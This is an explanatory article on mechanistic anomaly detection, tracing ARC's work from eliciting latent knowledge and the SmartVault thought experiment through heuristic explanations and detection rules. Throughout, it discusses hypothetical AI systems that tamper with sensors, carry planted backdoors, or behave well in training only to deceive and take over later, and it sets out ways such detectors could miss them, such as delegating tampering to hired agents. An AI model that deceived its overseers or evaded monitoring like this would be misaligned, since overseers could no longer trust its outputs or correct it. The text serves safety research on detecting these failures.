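# Mechanistic anomaly detection: flagging outputs produced by unusual internal mechanisms

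## The problem and where it came from

Mechanistic anomaly detection is the AI safety research problem of noticing when a neural network produces an output through a different internal mechanism from the one behind similar outputs on trusted examples. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Paul Christiano founded, posed the problem in November 2022. It grew out of ARC's earlier question of how to learn what a model knows about the world when no human can check its answers.

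Both questions go back to one thought experiment in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). A diamond sits in the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators. The machinery is too complicated for any human to operate well enough to stop a skilled thief, so an AI system operates it. The system's central part is a predictor, a model that takes in the current camera footage and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the cameras would record next. People watch predicted videos and judge whether the outcome looks good, and a second model learns to imitate their judgements. A search procedure then goes through many action sequences and carries out the one whose predicted video the second model scores highest.

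This training loop uses only camera images of the diamond. Suppose one plan traps the thief, and another lets him leave with the diamond after he fixes a photograph of it in front of the lens. Both plans produce the same final image, so they get the same score. The second is a case of sensor tampering, which means making the measurements look good without making the measured thing good. Further training on camera images cannot distinguish the two plans, because a perfect predictor of footage predicts faked footage as accurately as real footage, and people who see only the footage will give both the same label. More cameras would make tampering harder. Christiano and colleagues thought them worth having but would not rely on them, partly because a sophisticated enough plan might defeat them all, and partly because an owner who must keep adding sensors to protect himself from his own security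 system is already in a dangerous position.

The predictor should still contain the missing information. If it correctly forecasts the faked footage, down to a strip of bare wall where the photograph hangs crooked, it must represent the photograph in some form, and in that sense it "knows" about the tampering. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is ARC's name for the problem of getting a model to report such knowledge even when humans cannot check the report.

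The obvious approach is to add a second output to the predictor, a reporter that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal, and to train it on scenes simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. Two different reporters would pass that training. The one the Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants, the direct translator, reads the predictor's internal state and puts it into human terms. For example, if the predictor stores what lies at each point in space, the translator looks up and reports the diamond's location. The other, the human simulator, takes the predicted video and works out what a person watching it would conclude. On scenes that people judge correctly, both reporters give the same answers and have the same training loss. If the labelers make mistakes, the human simulator has a lower loss because it reproduces them. The reporters' answers differ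 on scenes too intricate for people to judge. ARC's *ELK prize results*, a summary of a contest it ran in early 2022, describes two worlds with identical camera images, one where the diamond is safe and one where the camera has been hacked. Because the images are identical, the human simulator gives the same answers in both worlds.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a formal version of this worry. In its causal model of training, the evaluator may be unable to observe the fact in question, such as whether a piece of code is correct, so the reward follows the evaluator's best guess. Suppose the evaluator never errs during training but would err in some situation outside it. Then any training method that has no preference among equally capable agents may produce a simulator of the evaluator instead of an honest agent. If the evaluator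 makes learnable mistakes during training, every fully capable agent is a simulator of the evaluator. The first result shows that such training can't guarantee an honest agent, but it doesn't estimate how often training would fail to produce one. Christiano and colleagues had likewise thought it unclear which reporter gradient descent would find. The proof also assumes that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables. In the announcement of its 2021 report, *ARC's first technical report*, ARC had said the core difficulty was mapping an AI's model of the world onto a human's, so the theorem deals with an easier case than the one ARC had in mind.

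Before there was a theorem to support this, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) warned in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, its call for contest entries, that better data alone would probably not solve ELK. It said entrants would probably have to "open up the black box", with a training objective that depends on the model's structure, not just its behaviour.

### From honest answers to normal reasons

The idea that became mechanistic anomaly detection appears in an appendix to the 2021 report. Christiano and colleagues list ways that footage could show people living happily when they are not. The camera may face a moving picture, or the people on screen may be automata or actors trained to look content. Each trick breaks the usual causal link between healthy people and healthy-looking footage, and the footage still looks normal only because someone worked hard to make it so. ARC needed the model's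 answer in these cases to differ from its answer in the ordinary case. The model did not have to describe the trick, and ARC would have accepted even "it just happened by chance".

In November 2022, Christiano made this the whole plan in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a post on joint work with Mark Xu. He split the task into finding the normal reason the diamond appears on camera and checking, for each new input, whether it appears for that reason.

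Finding the normal reason requires a trusted set, a collection of examples on which people believe that both the model's outputs and the reasons for them are normal. Here it consists of scenes in which the diamond appears to stay in the vault because it does stay there. On those scenes the predictor's output has a very particular pattern. Millions of pixels form an image of a diamond, the image is consistent across camera angles, and it looks the same from one moment to the next. Christiano looked for an explanation of this pattern that uses only the weights and the kind of input, rather than one that appeals to training having made the output match reality, where diamonds stay put. Such an explanation should be possible because the weights settle what the network computes once training is over. He called it a mechanistic explanation. It would differ between predictors. One might treat objects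 as basic items with fixed properties, while another might simulate physics, with the diamond as a stable arrangement of atoms that keeps reflecting light in the same way.

Suppose the physics simulator predicts that a robber will swap the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The simulated atoms change, and the image stays the same only because the robber built something that reflects light as the diamond did, so the old explanation no longer applies. It also fails if the robber tampers with the cameras so that they no longer capture light from the diamond. Christiano extended the argument even to a replica that matches the diamond atom for atom. Normally the arrangement of atoms persists because small disturbances can't shift it, but here an enormous disturbance happened to leave everything in place. He suspected that no theft could keep the diamond on camera for the normal reason,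 and if some act did, he was willing to define it as not stealing the diamond. This is an intuition about a well-chosen example, and it carries over to real networks only if someone can supply a notion of explanation fine-grained enough to distinguish these cases.

### The abstract statement

The problem can also be stated without the vault. Let f be a function that runs the model on an input and returns a number measuring some property of the output, such as how strongly the model predicts that the diamond will appear safe. Let D be the trusted set, and let E[f] be the mean of f over D. For a new input x*, the value of f differs from this mean by f(x*) − E[f]. The task is to determine how much of this difference comes from the reasons that explain the variation of f on D, and how much comes from new reasons.

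Suppose f is the predicted probability that the cameras will show the diamond an hour from now. Its mean on the trusted set D is 0.80, with lower values on nights when the predictor forecasts a break-in and higher values on quiet nights. Tonight f is 0.99. The input is normal if the extra 0.19 comes from the forecast of a quiet night, because quiet nights are part of why f varies on D, but it is anomalous if the same increase comes from the forecast of a photograph in front of the lens.

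Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual things, whereas ARC wanted to find cases where a model processes an input in an unusual way. In a July 2023 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, Xu gave an example of the ordinary method, a factory that measures its widgets and holds back any that lie more than a few standard deviations from the average on two or more measurements. The two kinds of anomaly don't always occur together. A network that has learned to add may receive two numbers larger than any in its training data. If it adds them with its usual algorithm, Xu would not want an alarm, even though the input is an outlier.

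A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has planted in a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The trigger can be an everyday phrase or a few pixels, so the input can look normal even though the network processes it by a different mechanism. The Alignment Research Center proposed backdoors as its first test for detectors. In this test, researchers train a model f on a clean dataset and, at the same time, train it to return large numbers on a backdoored one. They then give the detector an input for which f returns a large number, and the detector must decide whether the backdoor is responsible. This setup guarantees that there are two mechanisms, anyone can check the detector's answer, and even a tiny network can contain a backdoor. The detector also sees the triggering input, unlike auditors who search a model for a dormant backdoor. Christiano expected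 this to make the task radically easier. He suggested making it hard again by letting the attacker decide how to plant the backdoor after the defender has committed to a detection method.

Since planted backdoors are artificial, he also wanted tests on distinctions that arise naturally. A language model may continue a story with a scream because it represents the character as frightened, or because it represents the character as excited. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live and die by fixed rules, two distant sensors may fire 200 steps apart because one glider (a small pattern that travels diagonally) passed over both, or because two separate gliders happened to arrive at the right times. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) starts from the observation that labels can often confirm that a network's output is correct without revealing whether a normal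 or an anomalous mechanism produced it.

### Deceptive alignment

Christiano hoped that the same method would help with deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training because that serves a different goal, which it may pursue openly later. His example is a video predictor that selects whatever outputs will lead to the most paperclips. It predicts accurately in training because an inaccurate predictor would not survive. After deployment, it gives deliberately false predictions to help a robot rebellion. Testing its outputs during training would reveal nothing wrong. But on the trusted set, its answers vary because its beliefs about the videos vary, while its decision to answer honestly stays fixed. After deployment, its answers vary with its strategy. A detector that traced the source of the variation might distinguish these cases, even though both involve the same parts of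 the network.

Filan raised a harder case with Xu, in which a model follows the same plan every day, which is to behave well until day 50 and then take over. The model checks the date each day, so its reasoning on day 50 is the same as before, and Filan asked where the anomaly would be. Xu replied that any argument for why the model behaved well in training has to include the step that the date check always gave the same result. That step is false on day 50, so the detector can raise an alarm without any indication of what the model will do next. Xu admitted that the same rule would flag a harmless date from a new year, which is an example of a wider objection about novel but innocent behaviour.

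The reply works only if the explanations are detailed enough, as Jenner (2024) pointed out in *A gentle introduction to mechanistic anomaly detection*. "The model is pursuing its own goals" is true both before and during a takeover attempt, so an explanation that stops there doesn't distinguish the two. It must also cover why a given output serves those goals, which should involve whether the model expects a takeover to succeed. Jenner also acknowledged that the "trusted" examples in this use already come from a model that is scheming against its overseers, so "normal" means usual, not necessarily benign. He thought such a detector could serve as the only defence if its users were highly confident in it.

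An alarm lets the operators shut the system down and retrain it on the flagged input. Christiano conceded that this would not be enough in some settings, because even a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe or because nobody can supply the right output for that input. Xu hoped that sensor tampering and deception would turn out to be more closely related than researchers had supposed. In both, the model starts to select its actions by a different mechanism from the one it used in training, and a detector would have to detect that change without needing to recognise deception or hacking as such. Xu left open whether this is easier.

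### No human has to understand the mechanism

Mechanistic interpretability, the effort to work out in human terms what the parts of a network do, could in principle catch the same cases. Jenner compared the two approaches using a toy predictor that first computes the state of the vault (diamond safe, diamond gone behind a screen, or diamond gone with no screen) and then computes the camera image. Researchers who study the predictor only on inputs without tampering can understand just the parts that matter there. Those parts no longer account for the image once a screen goes up, because a part the researchers haven't examined now affects the image. Detecting this change requires a record of which parts normally account for the output, but nobody has to know what those parts mean.

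If people don't have to understand the explanations a detector relies on, it can use ones that no person could read, but its alarms then don't reveal what caused them. Jenner imagined a company staffed entirely by AI systems, whose owner uses a detector to decide when to pay for a deeper audit. If even a deep audit couldn't establish what happened, he thought the owner might have to assume the worst about whatever the detector flagged. This approach may still help interpretability researchers. Christiano thought their field lacked tasks for measuring progress, and that backdoors and screaming characters could provide them.

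Jenner and his collaborators, who work independently of ARC, study the problem experimentally and will try any workable stand-in for an explanation, including statistics of a network's internal activity. ARC wanted a precise account of what an explanation is, but said in November 2022 that it did not yet have one. Such an explanation would be weaker than a proof but would still fail when the reasons for the network's behavior changed.

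## Explaining why a network behaves as it does

In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, published in the same month that ARC posed the problem, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) described the kind of explanation they hoped to build. A heuristic explanation, or heuristic argument, is a chain of reasoning that starts from the calculation that produces some quantity, such as a network's average output, and ends in an estimate of that quantity. The argument remains open to revision.

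A proof checker takes a statement and a proposed proof, and returns "true", "false" or "don't know". The proposed heuristic estimator would instead take a statement and any number of arguments, and always return a best guess, even with no arguments. It has to accept several arguments because no single one is conclusive. If one person finds a reason to believe the statement and another finds a reason to doubt it, the estimate should reflect both.

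Proofs are usually much harder to find than estimates, so ARC doesn't ask for them. A proof must rule out every correlation or coincidence that could upset its conclusion, whereas an estimate only has to reflect the ones somebody has noticed. An estimator that used only proven facts could also give absurd answers. Suppose A and B are each either 0 or 1, but are defined in such a complicated way that nobody can prove anything more about them. All anyone can prove about the product AB is that it lies between 0 and 1, so an estimator that takes the midpoint gives a probability of 1/2 that A and B are both 1. It also gives 1/2 for each of the other three combinations of A and B, so the four probabilities add up to 2. A sensible first guess is 1/4 for each.

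### The presumption of independence

The presumption of independence is the rule that, when nothing is known about how two random variables X and Y are related, the first estimate of E[XY] should be E[X] × E[Y]. The estimate changes once an argument shows that X and Y are related.

Christiano and his co-authors took their main example from number theory. A random whole number up to N is prime with probability of about 1/ln N. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are unrelated, both hold with probability 1/(ln N)², which suggests that there are infinitely many such pairs, though nobody has proved it. The two events are linked, because any prime x above 2 is odd, so x + 2 is also odd and therefore twice as likely to be prime. Correcting for all the known links raises the estimate by about 30%. The same rule also predicts infinitely many prime pairs x and x + 1, which is wrong because one of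 the two numbers is always even. The probability given by a heuristic estimate therefore covers only chance, not the risk that somebody will find a link that overturns the whole argument.

Mathematicians had reasoned like this for decades. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) cites Erdős and Ulam's 1971 heuristic argument for Fermat's last theorem, and names Terence Tao's 2012 account of the principle as perhaps the closest earlier attempt to formalise it. ARC wanted a general procedure that would accept good arguments of this kind and reject spurious ones. Christiano and colleagues listed six properties it should have, including that its estimates should add up correctly and that an irrelevant argument should not change them. They knew of no procedure with all six. They left out one attractive property, that each new argument should bring the estimate closer to the truth, because they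 thought valid arguments could make it worse. For example, if two links between X and Y cancel out, finding only one of them makes the estimate less accurate than finding neither.

In the vault example, with invented numbers, a camera and a pressure plate each read "safe" in 90% of cases. If they were independent, both would read "safe" in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases, and they would disagree in 18%. But they always agree, so both read "safe" in 90%. If "safe" is 1 and "not safe" is 0, the 9-point difference is the covariance of the two readings, which is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, or 0.90 − 0.81 = 0.09.

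The covariance of the two sensor readings is 0.09 because both sensors respond to the diamond. Let D be 1 when the diamond is there, which is 90% of the time, and 0 otherwise. The variance of D is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Each reading is a copy of D, so the covariance of the readings equals the variance of D. This argument derives the covariance without looking at how often the sensors agree. Measuring it by watching the sensors would give the same figure but wouldn't explain it.

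### Carrying the estimate through the layers

The same calculation can be done one layer at a time in a neural network, which has many more quantities than the two sensor readings. Covariance propagation represents each layer's activity over all inputs by a mean for every neuron and a covariance for every pair of neurons. It treats the activity as if it were normally distributed with those means and covariances.

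Each layer first takes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs. The means and covariances of these sums can be calculated exactly. If W is the matrix of weights, m the list of the previous outputs' means and C the table of their covariances, the new means are Wm and the new covariances are WCWᵀ. The two sensors are the smallest case, where one source, D, feeds two outputs with weight 1 each.

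The layer then applies a nonlinear activation function to each sum, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The results no longer follow a normal distribution. The method works out their means and covariances as though the sums had been normal, drops everything else about their distribution, and moves on to the next layer. For two normal inputs with covariance c, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, use a formula that gives the covariance of the outputs as a series:

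a₁b₁c + a₂b₂c²/2 + a₃b₃c³/6 + …

The a's and b's depend on the activation function and on the mean and variance of each input, and a₁ and b₁ are the function's average slopes. For example, suppose two inputs to ReLU each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is 0.2. ReLU's slope is 0 half the time and 1 the other half, so its average slope is 0.5. The first term is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05, and the second adds about 0.003. The exact covariance of the outputs is about 0.0532, so two terms are nearly enough. In a random network with layers n neurons wide, the covariance between different neurons is typically no larger than about 1/√n, so the later terms shrink quickly as the network gets wider. A neuron's own variance doesn't shrink, so Wu and colleagues calculate it separately.

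Covariances describe only pairs. Suppose A and B are the results of two fair coin tosses, written as +1 or −1, and C is their product. Any two of the three are independent, so every covariance between them is zero. Yet A × B × C always equals 1, while it would average 0 if all three were independent. Cumulants can describe such cases. The first-order cumulants are the means and the second-order ones are the covariances. The higher-order ones, which are all zero for a normal distribution, measure relationships among three or more quantities that the lower-order ones miss. Cumulant propagation carries cumulants through the network up to a chosen order. A higher order generally gives a better estimate on random networks, but each extra order multiplies the computation by roughly n.

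In 2022, the AI safety group Redwood Research introduced causal scrubbing, a method based on a rival notion of what it means to explain a network. A researcher proposes which parts of the network matter for a behaviour and what they respond to. The method then replaces activity inside the network with activity from other inputs, wherever the proposal implies that the swap should make no difference, and measures how much of the behaviour remains. It can therefore be used on existing networks. But it tests an explanation by running the network on samples, whereas ARC wants to derive a numerical estimate of the behaviour from the explanation itself.

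### What stops good behaviour from being a brute fact?

ARC hopes that a search, probably by gradient descent, will find these explanations while the network trains, rather than people writing them. The search needs a rule for what to explain, and David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, thought the plan was most likely to fail at this step.

His 2025 objection starts with a language model that continues "Barack" with "Obama". The model does this because of American political history, and nothing inside the network explains it further, so any explanation of the network has to include it as a brute fact about the training data. But the model also behaves well whenever people ask it to, at least in tests. If the search for an explanation is allowed to treat that as another brute fact, the result gives no information about whether the model is being deceptive.

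Demanding deeper explanations everywhere causes the opposite problem. Matolcsi imagined a model that knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has no theory connecting the two. A search rewarded for connecting them might spend its computing time rediscovering Newton's law of gravity, which the model never used, and run out before reaching anything relevant to deception. Matolcsi saw no workable way to direct the search to the right facts.

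Christiano replied in 2026, after returning to ARC, and agreed that the worry had been reasonable in 2025. At the time, ARC expected to accept some facts about computations without explanation, such as a chess model's rule that a queen is worth nine pawns, and it was hard to say why "the model tells the truth" should be treated differently. ARC has since dropped that idea and now wants to explain everything that follows from the computation alone, including exactly how much a chess model's chances fall when it loses its queen against a given opponent. It takes as given only facts about where the data come from, and it prefers those facts to be simple.

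On this view, "Obama" following "Barack" qualifies because it is a simple fact, which the model stores in a tiny share of its parameters. "This model always behaves well when asked" doesn't qualify, because stating it as a fact about the data requires describing the model, so it is about as complicated as the model. Good behaviour would have to follow from simpler facts about the data and the network's own workings. Christiano also thought that ARC no longer needed to limit the search as Matolcsi feared. The search would build one explanation of the whole model, with roughly as many parameters as the model has, and use extra computation to handle unstructured detail when someone asks a question.

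In the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Mike Winer gives a reason for treating data more leniently than models. We can't deduce how many users will ask for homework help and how many for relationship advice, so we have to count them. He argues that this is safe because training has pushed the model's parameters towards looking good to people, and perhaps towards fooling them, while the world that produces the data has been under no such pressure. That seems right for homework questions, but less clearly so for data that an attacker has poisoned or another AI system has written.

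The reply gives a principled place to draw the line, but nobody has shown that a search can find that line in a trained network. Christiano said that some data have no description simpler than the behaviour they produce. He expected the separation to work for models that do interesting internal work, such as planning, and he considered such work a precondition for misalignment. He thought ARC could test this fairly quickly once it could explain networks whose whole environment is a well-defined computation. ARC can't explain such networks yet, and Winer writes that it has spent very little time on real-world data.

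### Competing with sampling

For its first few years, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had no standard for deciding whether an explanation was good enough. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets out the one it adopted that year, the matching sampling principle. This is the conjecture that a good enough explanation always lets someone estimate a network's average output at least as accurately as they could by running it on random inputs, with about the same amount of computing.

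Running a network on 1/ε² random inputs gives an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of its output. According to the principle, every network architecture has an estimator that can match this error in a similar running time, given the network's weights and an explanation no longer than a fixed multiple of the weights' length. Someone could cheat by writing the answer into the explanation, so ARC requires the same explanation to work for whichever question about the network is randomly chosen, and averages the error over those questions.

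The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a term ARC has no formal definition for. ARC gives the example of a network that takes n-bit inputs. A crude argument suggests that its average output is 0, but it returns 1 on each of the hundred inputs tried. A sampling method would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator would give 100/2ⁿ, because it revises the estimate only for those hundred inputs unless there is a reason to think that the rest are similar. If the network does always return 1, ARC believes that there is a short reason for it, which the explanation has to supply. This requirement matters for deceptive alignment, where good behaviour on the inputs someone has tried is poor evidence about the others.

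In practice, explaining a network's behavior is useful for estimating the probability of rare failures. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Someone who knows that it requires these conditions, and that they are independent, can estimate each probability separately with about three million samples in total, then multiply them to get 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the same probability by counting catastrophes would take about 10¹⁸ samples.

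So far ARC has met its standard mainly in random settings. In 2025 it reported methods that competed with sampling on several mathematical problems, such as estimating how often a random logical formula is true. The main result on neural networks came in May 2026, when Wu and colleagues applied cumulant propagation to wide networks with random weights. They proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, their best method needs about 1/n as much computing as sampling, where n is the network's width. The proof assumes polynomial activation functions. In experiments on ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, their methods beat sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. The advantage was larger for rarer events, but the methods perform less well relative to sampling as networks get deeper.

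This is good evidence that the mathematics works, but much weaker evidence about the networks that matter for safety. A network with random weights hasn't learned anything, so the explanation can be empty and the hard part of the problem doesn't arise. The Alignment Research Center also began work on two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained. It doesn't expect cumulant propagation to be enough for these networks, because in the worst case the largest cumulants can be the high-order ones that the method drops. In 2025 it reported substantial progress but no full solution.

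Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond what the program does. If someone scrambled a network's weights this way, studying them afterwards would be hopeless. Winer says ARC's way around this is to watch training and record each piece of structure as it appears. He admits that ARC does not fully understand any non-trivial example of this, and says that continued failure to find one it does understand would be "a huge red flag".

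### Christiano's odds

Christiano (2026), in *Returning to ARC*, describes ARC's programme as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. He thinks this is very likely, and mathematicians and physicists mostly work as if it were true. The second is that explaining what a network does isn't much harder than training the network to do it. He hopes that gradient descent can find the explanations as it finds the behaviours, and is somewhat encouraged by the history of mathematics, where people have usually managed to explain by hand the patterns they found by hand. But he puts the chance that this second bet is right at "less than 50-50".

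He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Those goals are to explain models trained on real-world data, automatically and efficiently, and to use the explanations to answer questions that researchers can't answer by sampling. Matolcsi recalled that his colleagues usually put the chance of success at 10–20%, but his own estimate was much lower. These are personal judgements with no track record to check them against.

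Christiano thinks that if the approach fails, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. One early test is AlgZoo, a collection of very small networks trained on tasks such as finding the second-largest number in a list. In the discussion below *Returning to ARC*, someone replying on ARC's behalf said that ARC couldn't yet explain even the simplest networks to its own standard, and that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone.

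## Using an explanation to flag tampering, and the objections

If ARC had an explanation of why the predictor so often forecasts footage of a safe diamond, it would contain many separate reasons, since a large network might use a thousand rules of thumb to predict that an image will stay the same. Tampering could be one of these reasons. Even if no trusted scene contains tampering, the predictor may assign it a small probability in scenes of that kind. People can't read the explanation, so they can't find the bad reasons and remove them.

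Christiano proposed a rule for this situation in the appendix to the Alignment Research Center's 2022 post. Developers prepare the trusted set so carefully that bad reasons can account for only a tiny share of the cases in which the diamond appears safe, and they choose a number ε larger than that share. A sub-explanation, which keeps only some of the mechanisms in the full explanation, is "plausibly good" if it still accounts for at least 1 − ε of the behaviour on the trusted set. The complete collection of good reasons would pass this test, but nobody knows which of the passing sub-explanations it is, so the rule flags a new input if any plausibly good sub-explanation fails to account for the model's prediction on that input.

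Suppose that in 90% of the trusted cases the diamond appears safe because nobody tries to steal it, in 9.99% because the system stops a thief, and in 0.01% because someone tampers with the sensors. If ε is 0.001, a plausibly good sub-explanation must account for at least 99.9% of these cases. A sub-explanation that omits tampering still accounts for 99.99%, which is enough. It can't account for a new scene in which the diamond appears safe only because of tampering, so the rule flags that scene. A sub-explanation that omits stopped thefts accounts for at most 90.01%, which is too little. Every plausibly good sub-explanation therefore includes stopped thefts, and the rule raises no alarm when the system stops a thief.

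When each case has a single reason behind it, as here, the rule flags any reason whose share of the trusted set is ε or less. If the developers set ε too low, say at 0.00005, every plausibly good sub-explanation must include tampering, so the rule misses it.

The rule also needs a limit on what a sub-explanation may leave out. Suppose it could leave out individual scenes, such as "nights when a moth crosses the third camera at 2:14". It would still explain the trusted set almost as well, but if tonight is such a night, it would not explain tonight. Every input has some peculiarity like this, so the rule would flag everything. Christiano wanted choosing a sub-explanation to resemble picking terms from a sum, rather than training a classifier that can label any case good or bad. He acknowledged that real explanations don't divide neatly into terms, but he was optimistic that the idea would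 carry over.

The rule can still flag ordinary inputs. If ε is one in a billion and diamonds stay put because of a billion equally important kinds of object permanence, each kind is as rare as tampering is allowed to be. Christiano considered this problem mild. Developers could choose a smaller ε, or ask the AI for plans that rely on each reason about as often as the trusted set does.

### When a good defence looks abnormal

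A much worse kind of false alarm occurs if thieves rarely visited the vault while the developers collected the trusted set. Suppose the shares are 0.9994 for no theft, 0.0005 for stopped thefts and 0.0001 for tampering, with ε still at 0.001. Without stopped thefts, the other reasons cover 0.9995 of cases, which is now enough. The rule therefore flags a successful defence of the diamond as well as tampering.

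In this example an ε of 0.0002 would separate the two, but the developers would have to know that tampering was rarer than that. If no thief had ever tried, stopped thefts might be no more common in the explanation than tampering, and then no ε would separate them. This is the main objection to the approach, and Christiano raised it himself. People want powerful AI systems partly because they might find new solutions, and a detector that works this way could flag a new solution just as it flags a trick. In a comment on the Alignment Research Center post, the reader Vaniver argued that important cases would typically involve such new solutions. A drug that cures a previously incurable cancer can't work "for the normal reason", because there are no earlier cures to compare it with.

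Christiano replied to Vaniver that the patient may be healthy for a new reason, as long as the patient appears healthy on camera for the normal one. A system could still find defences that no human understands, provided the path from the diamond to the camera image stays the same. He also thought that for deceptive alignment it may be acceptable to flag every unfamiliar situation and have overseers review it. Review doesn't solve the original problem, where people can't tell from the footage what happened.

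His most important reply was a way to separate the safety of the diamond from the reasons for it. He thought the problem couldn't be fixed with only one sensor, because "the normal reason the camera shows a diamond" refers to the whole chain of causes rather than any one point on it. With a camera and a pressure plate, a detector can look for the point where the causes of the two readings meet. They meet at the diamond being safe, both when nobody comes and when the system stops a thief. If a robber fakes both readings, the causes no longer pass through that point.

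The robber is also a common cause of both readings, so the detector has to treat the readings and their agreement separately. As before, it searches only sub-explanations that account for at least 1 − ε of the cases in the trusted set where both sensors look good. Christiano added the condition that a sub-explanation must also account for each individual reading on the new input. Among the sub-explanations that meet both conditions, the detector looks for the one that explains the least of the agreement between the sensors.

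If a robber has tampered with both sensors, a sub-explanation can keep the links from tampering to a good camera reading and a good plate reading but omit the link from tampering to their covariance. It loses almost nothing on the trusted set, where the diamond's safety explains why the sensors agree. On the new input, it accounts for both readings but not their agreement, so the detector raises an alarm. If the system has instead stopped a robber in a new way, the sub-explanation must include the link from the new defence to the diamond's safety to account for either reading, and the link from the diamond's safety to the covariance to account for the trusted set. Together these links account for the agreement, so the detector raises no alarm.

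Christiano thought this looked plausible for simple explanations such as cumulant propagation, but put it aside until ARC knew more about how its explanations would work. He was more confident in the choice of research problem than in this solution.

Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher, later tested the idea of a "usual reason" with a stranger case. A robber sends a swarm of nanobots to carry off the diamond. The AI builds its own swarm and shoots down the robber's, and the diamond drops back into place without leaving the vault. No trusted scene contains a nanobot. Matolcsi doubted that any boundary would classify this rescue as normal and sensor tampering as anomalous. The two-sensor proposal may not help either, because it requires the explanation to link the new defence to the diamond's safety, and an explanation of scenes without nanobots may contain no such link.

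Matolcsi's colleagues agreed that a detector built only from examples would flag some harmless events, but they expected only outlandish ones to trigger it. Matolcsi expected an alarm whenever a robber brought an unfamiliar type of drill. He wasn't sure this was a real disagreement, since nobody had a working algorithm whose false alarms they could count.

### Half-finished tampering

ARC's later proposal relies on a difference between protecting a diamond and faking footage of it. Suppose an AI plans to protect the diamond honestly, and someone deletes half of the actions from its plan. The door may stay unlocked and the thief may get away with the diamond, but then every camera shows an empty pedestal. If the plan was to fake the footage, deleting half of it may leave one camera faked and another working, so only the first shows the diamond. A detector could use the predictor to work out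 what the cameras would show after various parts of a plan, and flag the plan if any part produces pictures that contradict each other. A completely new defence could pass this test, because the test doesn't compare it with earlier ones.

Matolcsi thought the idea was clever and might sometimes be useful, but he described two cases where it gives the wrong answer. In the first, the AI hires people to tamper with the cameras, or builds another AI to do it. If the detector deletes the hiring, no cameras are faked, and if it keeps the hiring, all of them are, so the pictures never contradict each other and the test misses the tampering. In the second, a robber attacks the cameras as well as the diamond, and the AI defends everything. Deleting half of the AI's actions leaves some cameras undefended, and the robber fakes those. The pictures then contradict each other, so the test flags an AI that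 did its job. ARC acknowledged the second weakness and had no solution when Matolcsi wrote in 2025.

ARC's possible answer to the hired tamperers was to delete parts of the explanation instead of parts of the plan. The explanation would include "the hired people will fake the first camera" and "the hired people will fake the second camera", and removing one of these would produce a contradiction. Matolcsi never understood how such a deletion would work. An honest defence also depends on facts such as the constancy of gravity, and he did not know whether removing that from the explanation would make the pictures contradict each other. In ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, Christiano suggests the more direct approach of supervising an AI's actions closely for signs that it is handing tasks to outside agents.

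A plan with 50 actions also has about 10¹⁵ possible subsets to delete, but Matolcsi expected an efficient search to cope with that. He was more concerned that the test had little to do with the rest of ARC's programme. Researchers can already delete parts of a plan, or add noise to a model's internal activity, and look for signs of deception. He supported such experiments but didn't see why they needed heuristic explanations.

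### Would a betrayal have a new reason?

Christiano hoped that anomaly detection could catch deceptive alignment, since a model's decision to be honest would stay the same throughout training and change when it turned on its overseers. Matolcsi shared Jenner's worry that the reason behind the decision stays the same. A deceptively aligned model does whatever is most useful for gaining power, both when it answers honestly in training and when it betrays its users. A detector that treats this broad reason as normal would miss the betrayal, while one that defines the normal reason much more narrowly would raise false alarms about anything unfamiliar.

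Vikrant Varma had raised a similar case in the comments on the 2022 post. A model might have read ARC's plan and reasoned deceptively throughout training, so that its deception is part of the explanation of its normal behaviour. Christiano answered by applying the ε rule to the model's decision to deceive or not. Suppose the model always deliberates about whether to tell the truth or turn on its overseers, and on every trusted input it concludes "tell the truth". A sub-explanation can replace that deliberation with the fixed answer "tell the truth" and still account for everything the model did in training. If the model then lies by predicting that a stolen diamond will remain in the vault, a sub-explanation with that fixed answer can't account for the prediction, so the rule flags it.

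An unchanging goal therefore doesn't defeat the rule by itself. But the rule works only if the explanation separates the decision from the rest of the model's reasoning, and the decision came out the same way in nearly all trusted cases. Matolcsi thought a schemer might already commit small, invisible acts of subversion during training. If these made up more than ε of the behaviour on the trusted set, no plausibly good sub-explanation could treat the decision as fixed. The rule would also flag harmless first-time choices, as Xu had conceded about the date check.

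### A slow, trusted model as the standard

Because it is hard to say what counts as an anomaly, ARC often worked on an easier problem called safe distillation. Suppose developers have a trusted model, T, that solves tasks by reasoning at great length. They train a second model, U, to solve the same tasks much faster, but fear that U may be a schemer. The detector has to flag any case where U acts differently from how T would have acted. It must do this in about the time U takes, so it can't run T and compare.

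This removes the philosophical difficulty, because T's answer determines what is normal, even in situations that never came up in training. It also seems possible in principle, because U learned to give the same answers as T and so should contain the information needed to predict T's answer. According to Matolcsi, the rough plan was to find parts of the two models that play equivalent roles, and use them to identify the parts of U that can predict T's answer without deception.

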